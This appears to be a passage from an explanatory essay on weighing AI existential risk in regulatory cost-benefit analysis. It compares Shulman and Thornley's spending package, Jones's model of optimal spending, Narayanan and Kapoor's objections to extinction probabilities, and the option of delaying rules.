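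Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, a 3 percent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these figures into a risk of at least 17 percent per century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

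They propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. They use deliberately cautious values, with $7 million per life, a discount rate of 7 percent, and every benefit arriving at the end of the decade:

181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

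The package passes easily and would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points. People already alive would gain about 80 percent of the life-years saved.

The obvious objection is that the 0.1-point figure is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley answer by imagining 1,000 worlds that differ only in ways that present evidence leaves open. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of them, and call this "a low bar". The thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence for it, and a sceptic can reply that the true figure might be one in 100,000.

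The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can draw on the record of Covid-19. That pandemic cost the US about $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar one by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. This is more than the measures would cost, even if nothing worse than Covid-19 ever happens. The measures against AI risk have no comparable record. They are also a small part of the package, at up to $10 billion for research on safety and governance. Using the same cautious values, this research would break even if it lowered the risk over the decade by about 15 in a million, or 0.15 percent of Ord's figure for AI. The argument for it therefore depends on whether $10 billion could achieve such a reduction.

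Much of the package is public spending, which Circular A-4 does not cover, though the Green Book would cover similar spending in Britain. A rule that restricts companies needs its own estimate of costs and effects.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head.

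His main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of the rest. If x is the total spent, in years of income, the remaining risk is:

0.5 percent + 0.5 percent × 0.5^x

In the model, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of income every year for ten years, which makes x equal to 1.58 and reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of income a year, and it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

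The ranges in the simulations are assumptions too. Jones drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent. When he raised the upper limit to 10 percent, the average spending rose to 20.7 percent of income. If only the risk in the main example is changed to 0.1 percent, the best choice is to spend nothing. The superforecasters' estimate is about 0.05 percent per decade, so the best choice at that risk would be to spend nothing even in this model, unless spending worked much better than Jones assumes.

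The main result is also hard to reconcile with Jones's starting values. Spending 15.8 percent of about $85,000 a year for ten years comes to roughly $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to compare a decade of spending with a value of life expressed in single years of consumption, which makes spending look about ten times as worthwhile as it should.

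A simpler version of his argument avoids this problem. Spending 1 percent of income for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, the spending would have to remove about a twelfth of it. This is a serious argument for large spending, but only if projects exist that would reduce the risk that much.

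### The case that the probabilities are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they object to governments acting on the published probabilities of extinction by AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or a tested theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should occur. AI forecasters have no similar past cases and no theory of how a society loses control of its machines, so they are left with personal judgment. Their written reasons seemed to Narayanan and Kapoor no better informed than ordinary speculation.

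A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimate of AI catastrophe is accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second could exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another.

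They also argue on political grounds that a government owes an explanation to people whose freedom it restricts, and should not base the restriction on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it banned the open release of AI models, for example, companies and researchers would bear a definite burden because of someone's guess. This is a stricter test than the one in the guidance. OMB wrote in 2003 that agencies did not need certainty before regulating, and officials routinely rely on disputed estimates. But extinction estimates differ by far more than most, and people burdened by a rule can reasonably ask where its main number came from.

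A reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends probabilities as a way to hold people to account, because others can check who has predicted AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI progress, but they disagree that skill at those forecasts carries over to rare disasters. The evidence so far favours their view, since the 2022 tournament found no significant link between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

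Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would raise it. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict others, which is a reasonable political principle but does not show that the risk is low.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. An agency can test whether a rule does so by counting only its ordinary benefits and leaving out extinction. To break even, the $5 billion testing rule would have to prevent about a quarter of the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, which is a lot to expect. The Commerce Department's $1 million reporting rule would have had to prevent only about 1/21,000 of those losses. Cheap measures can therefore pass without an estimate of catastrophe, while expensive ones may need one.

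### Using the estimates only in scenarios

As a compromise, an agency could use the estimates in scenarios but keep them out of the main total. It would publish the rule's ordinary costs and benefits, the 1.1-in-a-million threshold, and separate results under the experts' and the superforecasters' figures. Circular A-4 and the Green Book both allow this approach, which resembles the Institute of Medicine's advice on deep uncertainty. Officials could see that the decision depends on the risk and on how well the tests work, and the government would not be presenting a disputed average as its own finding.

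Shulman and Thornley's argument points to a weakness in this approach. Officials tend to remember the main total, which would still show a loss of $5 billion, and they have to weigh the scenarios somehow to reach a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor object that printing a probability in an official table gives a guess more authority than it deserves. The agency could meet part of this objection by publishing only the threshold and the evidence about how well testing works. Both sides could use that evidence. If trials showed that the tests rarely detect a dangerous model, the rule would look worse even to someone who thinks the danger is great.

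An agency could also wait for such evidence. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, recommend applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI while the government learns more, because new rules may impose unrecoverable costs. Circular A-4 supports this reasoning. If the testing rule would lower the yearly risk by 2 in a million, a year's delay gives up $8.8 billion in benefits and saves $5 billion in costs. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the expected value of the new information exceeds $3.8 billion.

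The same reasoning can favour acting early, because extinction is also irreversible. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if its harms cannot be undone. Whether to delay the rule or the technology depends largely on whether AI will cause smaller accidents before it causes a very large one. Some members of the 2026 expert panel expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules in time. If they are right, waiting to regulate will produce useful evidence, and the harm in the meantime will be tolerable. But if the first serious failure could cause extinction, the evidence would come too late to use.
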